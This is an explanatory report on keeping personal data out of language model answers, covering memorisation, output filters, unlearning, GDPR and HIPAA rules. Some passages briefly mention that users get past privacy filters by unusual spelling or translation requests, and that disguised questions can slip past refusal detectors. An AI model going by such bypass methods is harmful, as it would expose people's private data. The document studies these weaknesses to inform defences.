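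Search tools have improved since then. Barmina and colleagues mention SoftMatcha 2, which can find passages even if some words are different, missing or added. Their own tool looks for exact strings and also measures how much of each output nearly matches the documents it finds. Both tools are for tracing text to its source, and using them as filters would mean searching during every conversation. The index for OLMo 3's training data alone takes up 52 terabytes and required 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. Normally only the developer can build such an index, because most companies don't publish their training data. Neither kind of matching reliably catches a paraphrase, which can still disclose someone's illness.

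A developer could index only the phone numbers and e-mail addresses in the training data, and ignore spaces and capitals when comparing them with the model's output. This would catch Dana Whitfield's number in any sentence. But the index would itself be a huge directory of personal data. Scrambling the entries wouldn't protect it much, because there are few enough possible phone numbers for a thief to try them all.

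### Real, invented and public numbers

A filter that detects personal data by type needs no index, but it can't determine where a string came from. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-1.3B 5,000 prompts that asked for contact details. On average, it produced 1,632 different strings that looked like e-mail addresses, of which 27 matched the Enron data, and 939 that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 matched. The number of memorised strings may be higher, because others may have come from elsewhere in the training data. Masking all 2,571 strings would protect the owners of the 42 that matched, but most of the strings were probably invented.

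This is how the two kinds of filter would treat four phone numbers if both worked perfectly:

| Number in the answer | Filter by type | Filter with an index of training data |
|---|---|---|
| A private number the model memorised | Masks it | Masks it |
| A hospital switchboard, from the hospital's website | Masks it | Masks it |
| A number the model invented | Masks it | Delivers it |
| A number from the user's own prompt | Masks it | Delivers it, unless it is also in the training data |

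Neither filter distinguishes the first row from the second. Both numbers were on the web, but they differ in whether their owners want strangers to call. Giving the user the invented number can also cause harm, since it may belong to somebody.

### Cleaning the data first

If a phone number never enters the training data, the model can't memorise it. Developers who clean their data mostly search for personal data with patterns, because slower detectors would take too long on trillions of tokens. Subramani and colleagues ran their patterns over the Pile, a large public dataset, and found about 1.28 million apparent phone numbers. They estimate from a manual check that only about 278,000 were real. False alarms matter less here than in an answer, because nobody is waiting to read the text. But anything the patterns miss stays in the training data, including personal details with no fixed format,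 such as a sentence about someone's divorce.

Deduplication removes repeated text, which should help a great deal because repetition strongly affects memorisation. It works best on copies of the same document. If 50 different e-mails end with the same signature, removing duplicate e-mails leaves all 50 signatures in place. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models built for studying memorisation, also suggests diluting sensitive text with more training data and controlling when that text appears in training. It warns that measures like dilution may not remove the privacy risk completely.

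Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one training example. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. The formula means that including any one example can only slightly change the probability that training produces any given model. In practice, the software limits how far each example can move the parameters and then adds random noise.

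Suppose a model trained without Dana Whitfield's web page would have a one in a million chance of writing her number in reply to some prompt. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including the page can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. But the guarantee covers one example at a time. If her number appears in five examples, the limit is e⁵ times the original chance, or about 148 in a million, and with 50 examples the guarantee is worthless. Deduplication therefore remains useful.

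Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025) with differential privacy and detected no memorisation in it, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models it tested had memorised some text. However, differential privacy makes models less capable. Ippolito and colleagues noted in 2022 that this was why no leading large language model used it, and VaultGemma is still less capable than models trained without it.

### Unlearning and refusal

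Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier methods into two groups. Deletion methods change the model's parameters to make the unwanted answer unlikely. They often suppress one wording while related knowledge survives, and the model may produce nonsense in place of the old answer. Refusal methods detect questions about the unwanted subject and decline them. The replies are fluent, but the knowledge is still in the model, and a question the detector misses can bring it out. A refusal therefore doesn't show a person who asked for erasure whether their data has been removed.

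The method in *Distinguishable Deletion* combines the two. It uses a quantity called free energy, which comes from the scores (z) that the model gives to every possible next token:

E = −T × log(sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

T is a constant. With T = 1 and only three possible tokens, scores of 8, 1 and 1 give an energy of about −8.0, while scores of 1, 1 and 1 give about −2.1. Low energy is meant to indicate that the model has a confident answer, and high energy that it doesn't. The measure is imperfect because scores of 8, 8 and 8 give an even lower energy, about −9.1, although the model has no preference among the tokens.

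Training raises the energy of answers that the model should forget and keeps the energy of other answers low. When the model answers a question, the software checks the answer's energy and replaces the answer with a refusal if the energy is above a threshold. The refusal hides the nonsense that the model produces after deletion, and anyone who bypasses the refusal should find less of the knowledge left in the model.

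Yang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget facts about invented authors. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 9.55 for erasure, compared with 7.34 for the best of seven deletion methods, and barely affected what the model was supposed to remember. It also detected every question about the forgotten authors, even when the team disguised the questions to get past the detector. Under the same attack, one refusal method fell from 78% to 31% and another from 72% to 49%, though two others hardly changed.

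The models had at most eight billion parameters. Forgetting an invented author may also be easier than forgetting a real person whom thousands of documents mention. If a model refuses only when asked about people who requested removal, its refusals reveal who those people are, much as ChatGPT's blocked names did.

### When removing one person exposes another

The surest way to make a model unlearn data is to delete the data and train again, but the retrained model can output personal data that the old one didn't. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with e-mail addresses added, each appearing once, and used 25,000 prompts to see which addresses the model would output. Then they deleted the addresses it had output from the data, fine-tuned the original model again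 and repeated the same prompts. The new model output addresses that the first one hadn't. After four rounds of deletion, no more appeared.

Training is partly random, so a new model might reveal different addresses even if nothing had been deleted. To check, the team retrained five models without deleting anything. The models trained after deletions revealed more new addresses in every comparison, even when the team had deleted a random tenth of the addresses instead of the exposed ones. The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses fairly well, so they had apparently been close to memorised from the start.

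Adding some people's data to training can expose other people's data. A model fine-tuned on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, while one fine-tuned on all of them revealed 283. Among people whose addresses were in the data from the beginning, the number exposed rose as much as 7.5 times. Some addresses became extractable only after later training on similar names, so putting sensitive data early in training doesn't guarantee that the model will forget it.

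These experiments used small models and only e-mail addresses. If the effect also occurs in large models, a company that deletes people's data one request at a time should check after each retraining whether the model repeats anyone else's data. Removing all e-mail addresses at once would avoid the problem, at least for addresses. An output filter has no such side effect, because adding a name to its list doesn't change the model.

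### How much this route matters

For most users of current assistants, memorised data is probably a smaller risk than data the system has just looked up or saved. In Jarin and colleagues' test of saved memory, Gemini's e-mails to an outsider disclosed 71% of the personal details at least once, including a home address and a mother's maiden name. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) found that assistants using stored memories can reveal someone's connection with a sensitive service in an ordinary answer that didn't need it. Google's tests of memorisation found no personal data. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the memory tests used details that users had recently given the assistant, but assistants in normal use also have access to such details.

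A model is unlikely to have memorised an address that it saw once, but a search engine can find an address that appears on only one page, and that page may be up to date. A filter that compares answers with the training data would miss an address that first appeared online after training.

Memorisation matters more if the page containing the data has since been deleted. Someone who persuades a website to delete an old article can stop search engines from finding it, but a model trained on the article may still repeat it. Memorisation is also a concern for companies that fine-tune models on their own customer records, because those records may never have been public. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the amount of personal data such models reveal varies with their size, design and language, so a test of one model is weak evidence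 about another. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter.

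## What does European data protection law require?

An output filter leaves memorised data in the model, and European law may apply to the model as well as to its answers. The GDPR covers all "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, consulting, using and disclosing it. Refusing to answer therefore doesn't exempt a system from the GDPR. If the hospital's assistant opens Marta Lindqvist's record and then declines to write the letter, it has still processed her data, and the hospital must be able to justify that.

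### Who is responsible for an answer

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. The hospital is the controller for the letter to Dr Okafor because it chose to have an assistant draft letters from patient records. The company that runs the model is normally its processor. If that company also uses the hospital's prompts to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal justification.

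Whether a developer is a controller depends on who actually makes the decisions. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a summary of recommendations from the French data protection authority, gives the example of a developer whose customer sets only a goal. The developer is a controller if it designs the system to reach that goal, even though it is working for somebody else.

Responsibility also depends on which part of the system supplied the data. People may think a model has memorised something about them when the answer came from a web search or a store of documents. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) explains that if a customer has added its own documents to a system, people must take complaints about those documents to the customer. This usually helps the person complaining, because deleting a file is much easier than changing a model.

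Responsibility for inferences is harder to assign. A draft of the same guidance, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), made a chatbot's user, rather than its provider, responsible for personal data that the model inferred from a prompt. Under the draft, someone who asked a chatbot where the writer of an anonymous post lives would be responsible for the answer. But the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the writer might have had nobody to complain to. The final version leaves questions of responsibility to a later document.

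### What the duties mean for an answer

A controller needs one of six legal bases for processing personal data. A public hospital can rely on its public task. Chatbot companies usually rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. The interest must be lawful, specific and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Masking and refusing can both help to meet the second and third conditions, but neither creates a legal basis. If an assistant summarises complaints just as well with the names masked, a company that doesn't mask them will struggle to show that it needed the names.

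Data minimisation means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Rewriting is often the best way to meet this duty. For example, a hospital's letter to Marta Lindqvist's employer can confirm her sick leave without giving the diagnosis. But the principle doesn't require the hospital to mask her name in a letter to her doctor, who needs it. A refusal discloses the least, but it doesn't undo earlier excessive use of data. If the assistant loaded her whole record to answer a question about one appointment, it used too much data even if it then refused to answer.

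The duty of accuracy requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data. Replacement is risky because Dr Okafor may have a real patient called Helen Marsh, and the version of the hospital letter that uses that name could put a false diagnosis in her notes. Rewriting is safer because "a woman in her fifties" is vague but true. Refusing avoids repeating a false allegation, though the model may still produce it in reply to a different question.

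The strictest rule is the ban on processing special category data, which includes health data. A hospital can use the exception for medical care, but a public chatbot rarely has a similar exception when a stranger asks about someone's illness. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves is narrow. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which clarifies how the GDPR applies to AI models, cites a 2023 ruling against Meta on this point. The person must have meant to make the data public and done so by a clear action, so a newspaper article about their illness isn't enough.

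For a public chatbot, leaving out the sensitive detail is therefore the safest response. Masking works only if the detector recognises the detail, and the legal category covers more than most detectors look for. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation, which brings it under the prohibition. In the phrase "his husband, Tom", a filter that looks for names, phone numbers and addresses would at best mask "Tom" and leave "husband", which reveals the man's sexual orientation.

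The ruling against Meta creates a bigger problem for training. If an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them during collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole collection under the prohibition. It is hard to see how anyone could scrape the web for training text without collecting such an item. Changing how a model answers can't fix this, which is one reason the EU is considering a change to the law.

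### Correcting, erasing and objecting

People can ask a controller to correct wrong data about them (rectification) or to delete data (erasure). They can also object, because of their particular situation, to processing based on legitimate interest. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. None of these rights is absolute. For example, the right to erasure does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, so a mayor couldn't use it to hide a real scandal.

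With a saved memory or a retrieved document, the operator can edit or delete the entry. With a trained model, it usually can't find the parameters that hold one person's data, and unlearning is still unreliable. A filter is then the cheap alternative, and how well it serves depends on the right:

| Right | What a filter or refusal achieves | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Rectification | Hides the wrong statement | Doesn't supply the right one |
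| Erasure | Stops the data from appearing in answers | Doesn't delete it from the model |
| Objection | Stops one use of the data | Doesn't stop others, such as further training |

An output filter comes closest to satisfying an objection. The Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on Google is a partial precedent. It gave people the right to have certain links removed from the results of a search for their name. The page stayed online, and other searches could still find it. Like a filter, this made the information harder to reach without deleting it. The comparison is imperfect because somebody else had published the page, whereas a model's developer chose the training data and made the model.

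Refusing to discuss private individuals can breach a person's rights if they are asking about their own data. The GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their data, and CNIL expects a developer that finds memorised data about someone to show that person examples of the outputs.

### The disputes over false statements

The right to rectification has caused the most trouble for chatbots, because a model can produce a false statement that nobody wrote. In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without blocking all other information about the person.

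The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. All of this was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. These true details made the story more believable, and they make it difficult to argue that the answer was about a fictional person.

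In March 2025, noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on Holmen's behalf and asked it to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. By then, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the story. But noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model, and that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't excuse a false accusation of murder. The Austrian complaint had gone to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator said in March 2025 that it was still handling that complaint.

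Web search gives the user a correct answer, which is most of what Holmen would want. But it is an unreliable way to rectify data, because it works only when the assistant searches and finds accurate information. For a private person there may be none to find, and the model's answer is then a guess.

Italy's regulator stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023 and allowed the service to return a month later, after OpenAI made several changes. One change let people request the erasure of false information about them, because OpenAI said that correcting it was not yet technically possible. The regulator therefore accepted erasure in place of correction, at least for a time.

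In December 2024, the same regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, mainly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform people properly, but also for an unreported data breach and weak age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, so the regulator's decision is weak support for any claim about what the GDPR requires of a chatbot.

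### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If a model contains Holmen's personal data, he can demand changes to the model. If it doesn't, he can only make demands about its answers, and a good filter might satisfy the law. European regulators have disagreed about this.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data. A model breaks text into tokens and learns numerical relationships between them. No single token contains information about a person, and the model has no entry for Holmen to look up. When it writes about him, it generates new text from these relationships. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but it thought such attacks could take so much effort that they would not count legally.

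On this view, merely storing a model is not processing personal data, and the rights to correction and erasure apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. It also follows that a company can lawfully use a model that another developer trained unlawfully. The Hamburg authority did not exempt chatbots themselves, because an answer about Holmen is personal data wherever it came from.

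The EDPB took a different position in its Opinion, after the Irish regulator asked for a common view. It held that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that the connection isn't apparent, and that a model's parameters can retain training data in this way. This answers the argument about tokens. A compressed file also contains no readable sentences, but it still holds the document. The better argument for the Hamburg view is that no realistic method can recover most of the training data about most people.

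The EDPB deals with that argument through a test that regulators apply to each model separately. A model is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant:

- the probability that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training data directly from the model
- the probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

When regulators assess whether a model is anonymous, they must consider all the means of identifying people that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that only employees can access may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download. Some models, such as those designed to answer questions about people in their training data, can never count as anonymous.

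Both probabilities must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. The older models that Makhlouf and colleagues tested would fail because they revealed e-mail addresses that appeared often in training, even if they rarely revealed others. The EDPB treats resistance to known attacks as evidence about those attacks only, so passing tests doesn't show that a model would resist other attacks. If a developer can't document that its measures work, the regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability.

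National regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of the Opinion, but it doesn't bind the courts. In November 2025, a Munich court held in a copyright case that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. The ruling isn't a precedent for personal data, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that models store only relationships between tokens.

### Where output filters fit

To decide whether a model is anonymous, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) tells regulators to consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data through direct access to the model, as well as through queries. An output filter can reduce only the risk from queries. It makes a chatbot less likely to reveal someone's address in conversation, but does nothing if an attacker gets the model's parameters. A filter alone therefore can't make a model anonymous if outsiders can download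 it.

Filters can also help when a model isn't anonymous. A company that relies on legitimate interest can add safeguards to shift the balance if people's rights seem to outweigh that interest. The EDPB's examples include filtering outputs to prevent the model from repeating personal data, and replacing real names and e-mail addresses in the training data with invented ones. It also suggests letting people report prompts that reveal their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem.

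But a measure the GDPR already requires doesn't count as an additional safeguard when a company weighs its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. If minimisation obliges the hospital to keep diagnoses out of letters to employers, a filter that removes them only fulfils that duty.

CNIL's *AI* (2025) goes a little further and presents robust filters around a model as a way to avoid processing personal data at all. This fits the EDPB's test only if users have no way to reach the model except through the filtered system, so a company that publishes its model's parameters couldn't rely on filters.

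### The French guidance on requests about a model

Under CNIL's January 2026 guidance, a developer asked to correct, erase or stop using someone's data should first find out whether the model has memorised anything about that person. Developers often can't do this alone, so they can ask the person for prompts that bring out the data. If the developer can't rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling the person so. This approach is honest, but it leaves much of the work to people who may not know how to prompt a model.

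If a model contains the personal data, CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy because it removes the data. The developer deletes the data from the training set, trains the model again and gives users the new version. One round of training can handle many requests. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond to a request, or three for complex cases, and a filter can keep the data out of the model's outputs until the next training run.

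Retraining a large model for one person may cost far too much, and CNIL accepts this as a reason not to do it. The developer has to weigh the cost against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do. In one CNIL example, a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request for erasure from a large language model that draws on many public sources and properly informs its users about what certain public figures do. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a real customer's claim, and the developer must in principle offer that customer a solution. CNIL also mentions false accusations of crime as a reason for objecting, which is Holmen's situation.

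Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends output filters, provided that the developer can show they are effective and that users can't get around them. But the best detectors in current tests still miss personal data in long documents, and users have defeated many filters by using unusual spelling or asking for a translation. Taken literally, CNIL's condition would rule out most filters on the market, so regulators will presumably have to accept a weaker standard.

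CNIL also recommends that the filter use general rules, such as finding all names in an answer and replacing them with labels wherever producing personal data isn't the purpose of the system. In its view, a developer should only keep a list of people who have objected if general rules won't work.

A blocklist can expose the people on it. Suppose the plumber Dana Whitfield objects, and the developer adds her name to a blocklist. The model now answers questions about every plumber in town except her. Anyone who compares the answers can tell that she objected, and probably that the training data included her. Working out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model is called membership inference. ChatGPT's blocked names similarly drew attention to their owners. Under a general rule, the system treats Dana like every other plumber, so her redaction label reveals nothing about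 her.

A general rule, however, will mask many names that readers need, and it relies on a detector. If the detector doesn't recognise Dana's name, her objection has no effect, whereas a list would catch the name every time.

A developer could combine the two by using the list but giving the names on it the same label as other masked names. If the general rule already masks 95% of names and the list raises this to 100% for people who objected, their names are only about 5% more likely to be masked than anyone else's. Comparing answers would then reveal very little about who is on the list. The developer would still have to protect the list, as CNIL requires for any blocklist.

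### When the recipient sees only placeholders

European law calls it pseudonymisation when the hospital sends out Marta Lindqvist's record with placeholders and keeps the key. In September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether such data is still personal. The case was between the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks.

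After the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the SRB had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It sent some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each author's name. Only the SRB could link the codes to the names. Several authors complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB replied that the comments weren't personal data in Deloitte's hands.

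The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. It also held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people, including by combining the data with other sources. Finally, it held that the SRB's duty to inform people applied when it collected their comments, at which point it knew who they were. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

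So placeholders don't remove the hospital's duties. It holds the key, so the record remains personal data in its hands, and it has to tell patients that the company receives their data. Whether the record is also personal data for the company depends on what is left in the text. If the only detail left is that [PERSON_1] has a broken wrist, the record probably identifies nobody. A record that mentions Erdheim-Chester disease is much riskier, because a model with web search might find a patient who has written about having it. As re-identification tools improve, the same placeholders may no longer be enough to prevent identification.

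### The proposed Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU laws, including the GDPR. One proposed rule concerns special category data that ends up in an AI model despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. Developers would have to remove any such data they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

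This would create a limited exception to the prohibition on processing such data and give output filters a role in the GDPR itself. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that the developer would still need a legal basis such as legitimate interest, and that there is little guidance on how to erase sensitive data from a trained model.

On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on their own version of the Commission's proposal (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The table compares the two, mainly as reported in KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

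| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data found in a model or its training data | Remove it, or keep it out of outputs if removal takes disproportionate effort | Delete it, or keep it out of outputs if deletion isn't technically possible |
| Definition of personal data | Data isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if another can | Existing wording stays |
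| Pseudonymised data | Technical criteria to come from the Commission | A new article: not personal for a third party that can't identify the person, but processors always stay under the GDPR |
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI | Yes, with an unconditional right to object | Yes, with safeguards and the ordinary right to object |

The Council's exception covers only sensitive data that is in the training data incidentally, so a developer couldn't collect medical records on purpose and rely on a filter afterwards. The Council of the European Union's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also excluded sensitive data that a system receives while in use. If the October text keeps that limit, the hospital couldn't use this exception for the records it feeds to its assistant and would still need the exception for medical care. The June draft also allowed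 the fallback where removal would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because the developer would have to re-engineer the model. That wording matters because retraining a large model is nearly always possible but very expensive.

Most developers would probably use the fallback of filtering outputs. Their filters would have to find the kind of sensitive detail that Presidio mostly missed in the tests by Vats and colleagues. A legal duty to keep such data out of answers would be a strong reason to stop relying on simple detectors.

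The new article on pseudonymised data broadly follows the SRB ruling, but a company that processes data on someone else's behalf would remain under the GDPR even if it saw only placeholders. The model's provider would therefore still need a contract with the hospital and have to protect the data.

noyb objects most strongly to the article on legitimate interest. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies could use almost any personal data, including decades-old messages and data about people who were never their customers, as long as they did so "in the context of AI". It also regards the added safeguards as empty, because they refer to duties that already apply without them.

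The second point seems right about the right to object, which people already have whenever a company relies on legitimate interest. The first may go too far, because according to KIberblick, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, as that legal basis requires. Still, a law that names AI as an example of a legitimate interest would make it easier for companies to argue successfully that their interests prevail, and harder for someone like Holmen to show that his case is different.

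None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany among its supporters. According to KIberblick, the German government mainly complained about the protection of trade secrets. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and that its political groups still disagreed widely in early October. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then have to negotiate a common text, and any of these provisions could change. Until a new law takes effect, a developer that finds someone's diagnosis in its model has to rely on the existing exceptions, and keeping the diagnosis out of the answers doesn't by itself make holding it lawful.

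## What do American health, finance, education and state privacy laws require?

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, which binds nearly every organisation that processes personal data. Instead, separate laws cover particular organisations and the records they hold, so the same sentence can be strictly regulated in one system and almost unregulated in another. Suppose Marta Lindqvist lives in Minnesota and someone writes that she has Erdheim-Chester disease.

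| Where the sentence appears | Main federal privacy law |
|---|---|
| A letter from a hospital's assistant | HIPAA |
| The hospital's personnel file on her, if she works there | Not HIPAA, though employment laws apply |
| A disability office's file at the university where she studies | FERPA |
| A bank's notes on why she missed a loan payment | The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act |
| A message that her neighbour types into a public chatbot | None of these |

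Even in the last case, the chatbot's developer has to keep its own privacy promises, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. A state law such as California's may also apply.

### Who and what HIPAA covers

According to HHS, the federal health department, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process insurance data, and healthcare providers that carry out certain standard transactions electronically, which includes nearly every hospital. It also applies to their "business associates", the outside companies that handle health information for them. A company that runs the model behind a hospital's assistant is normally a business associate and needs a contract with the hospital. The company may de-identify the hospital's records, for example to train its own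 models on them, only if the contract authorises it.

HIPAA protects information about someone's health, care or payment for care if it identifies the person or could reasonably be used to identify them. An assistant can therefore disclose protected information without mentioning any illness, for example by repeating a name from a list of a clinic's patients. The same name listed with a phone number in a public directory isn't protected.

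HIPAA generally doesn't protect the copy of a medical record that a patient uploads to a public chatbot. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has created a part of ChatGPT for these uploads. Law professor Glenn Cohen warns in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that sharing records with AI can expose people to new risks. More records will probably leave HIPAA's protection this way, because a revised federal rule makes transfers to personal health apps free (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026).

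### The minimum necessary, except for treatment

HIPAA lets a hospital use and disclose health information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient each time. For most purposes, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the information to the minimum necessary. An assistant drafting an insurance claim can include the diagnosis and treatment dates, but should leave out a doctor's remarks about the patient's marriage.

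This limit doesn't apply when a hospital discloses information to another healthcare provider for treatment. The hospital can therefore send Marta Lindqvist's full diagnosis and history to Dr Okafor without masking anything. The limit also doesn't apply to disclosures made to the patient, authorised by the patient, or required by another law.

The treatment exception covers what providers send to and request from each other, but not every use of information inside a hospital. The hospital has to decide which staff need which kinds of information. As under the GDPR, an assistant that loads a whole record to answer a question about one appointment may break the rule, regardless of what its answer contains.

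The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the revised rule to add an exception for some disclosures involving health plans that are made to coordinate a patient's care. The exception would give assistants at insurers more freedom, but not until the rule takes effect in 2027.

### Two routes to de-identification

HIPAA no longer restricts a record once a hospital has de-identified it. Under European law, by contrast, a record with placeholders remains personal data for a hospital that holds the key. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification.

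The "Safe Harbor" route has a list of 18 identifiers to remove:

- names
- places smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of most ZIP codes (American postcodes)
- dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and e-mail addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
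- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The list covers the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but not the doctors. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient.

Under the "Expert Determination" route, someone with experience of statistical methods for protecting data decides which details to change. The expert must find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, even using other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS doesn't set a numerical threshold for "very small".

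Numbered labels such as [PERSON_1] fit both routes if the hospital doesn't share the key that links labels to people and doesn't derive the labels from the patient's details. Safe Harbor doesn't allow initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Scrambling a name with a standard formula and no secret key also fails, because a recipient can run guessed names through the same formula and compare the results.

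### One masked note, tested both ways

Here is an invented note about Marta Lindqvist:

> Marta Lindqvist, 55, of Grand Marais, Minnesota (ZIP 55604), was admitted under Dr Chen on 3 November 2026 with Erdheim-Chester disease. Her record number is 448120. She is first cellist in the county orchestra. Her husband, Erik, says her bone pain began in June.

A filter that looks for every specific item on the list would produce this:

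> [PERSON_1], 55, of [PLACE_1], Minnesota (ZIP 000), record [ID_1], was admitted in 2026 under Dr Chen with Erdheim-Chester disease. She is first cellist in the county orchestra. Her husband, [PERSON_2], says her bone pain began in [DATE_1].

Her age can stay because she is under 90. The ZIP code becomes 000 because the area whose codes begin with 556 has 20,000 or fewer people. It is the only such area in Minnesota on HHS's list, which uses the 2000 census, so "Minnesota" and "000" together still identify the region.

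The note still fails the Safe Harbor test because it identifies the patient as an orchestra's first cellist. An orchestra has only one, and HHS gives "current President of State University" as an example of a unique identifying characteristic. Ambiguous details are easier to keep. HHS would let a hospital leave "Newark, NJ" in a note if it wasn't clear whether the patient lived there or had only crashed a car there.

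If the filter also removes the cello, the result depends on what the hospital knows. Suppose the local paper has written about Marta Lindqvist's rare illness. The note fails if the hospital knows about the article and realises that it would identify her, but the same note passes if nobody at the hospital has seen the article. HHS says that knowing about studies of re-identification doesn't amount to actual knowledge, and it doesn't expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. This guidance makes less sense now that models have made it so easy to trace people, and it gives hospitals little reason to look for such articles.

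An expert has to assess whether someone could identify the patient. Erdheim-Chester disease is so rare that a 55-year-old woman who has it may be the only one in Minnesota, and a reader could find her name in the newspaper article. The expert would probably replace the diagnosis with "a rare blood disorder", give her age as a range and remove Dr Chen's name. With those changes, the expert might be able to keep the month of admission, which Safe Harbor requires removing.

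An expert might accept a more detailed note for researchers who need to know the disease and have signed an agreement not to identify patients than for a public chatbot. An expert can assess the method that produces the notes as well as a single batch, so in principle a hospital could get approval for a filter. The expert would need to know how often the filter misses identifying information. Some experts put a time limit on their findings, which seems wise while models are improving quickly.

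### What remains in stripped notes

Removing the items on the list protects people well in simple tables. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of Americans, while full date of birth, sex and full ZIP code single out most of them. But the estimate doesn't account for what doctors write in their notes.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) examines the details that remain in such notes in children's medicine, where many staff write in the same record, mention the child's caregivers and use the hospital's own abbreviations. The paper reports that prompts tailored to a particular hospital can find identifying details missed by both standard software and the human annotators who labelled the data used to test it. Among children with cancer, the name of a specialist centre, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together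 identify a patient even without any of the standard identifiers.

Applying the list correctly would remove the exact date in that example, but it could leave the year, the diagnosis and perhaps the centre. The paper argues that such clues fall under the list's final item. If so, a hospital that leaves them in hasn't met the Safe Harbor standard. That seems right for a combination that points to one child, though HHS's examples of unique characteristics are all single facts. The experiment was about finding missed details, so it doesn't show how many patients a stranger could identify.

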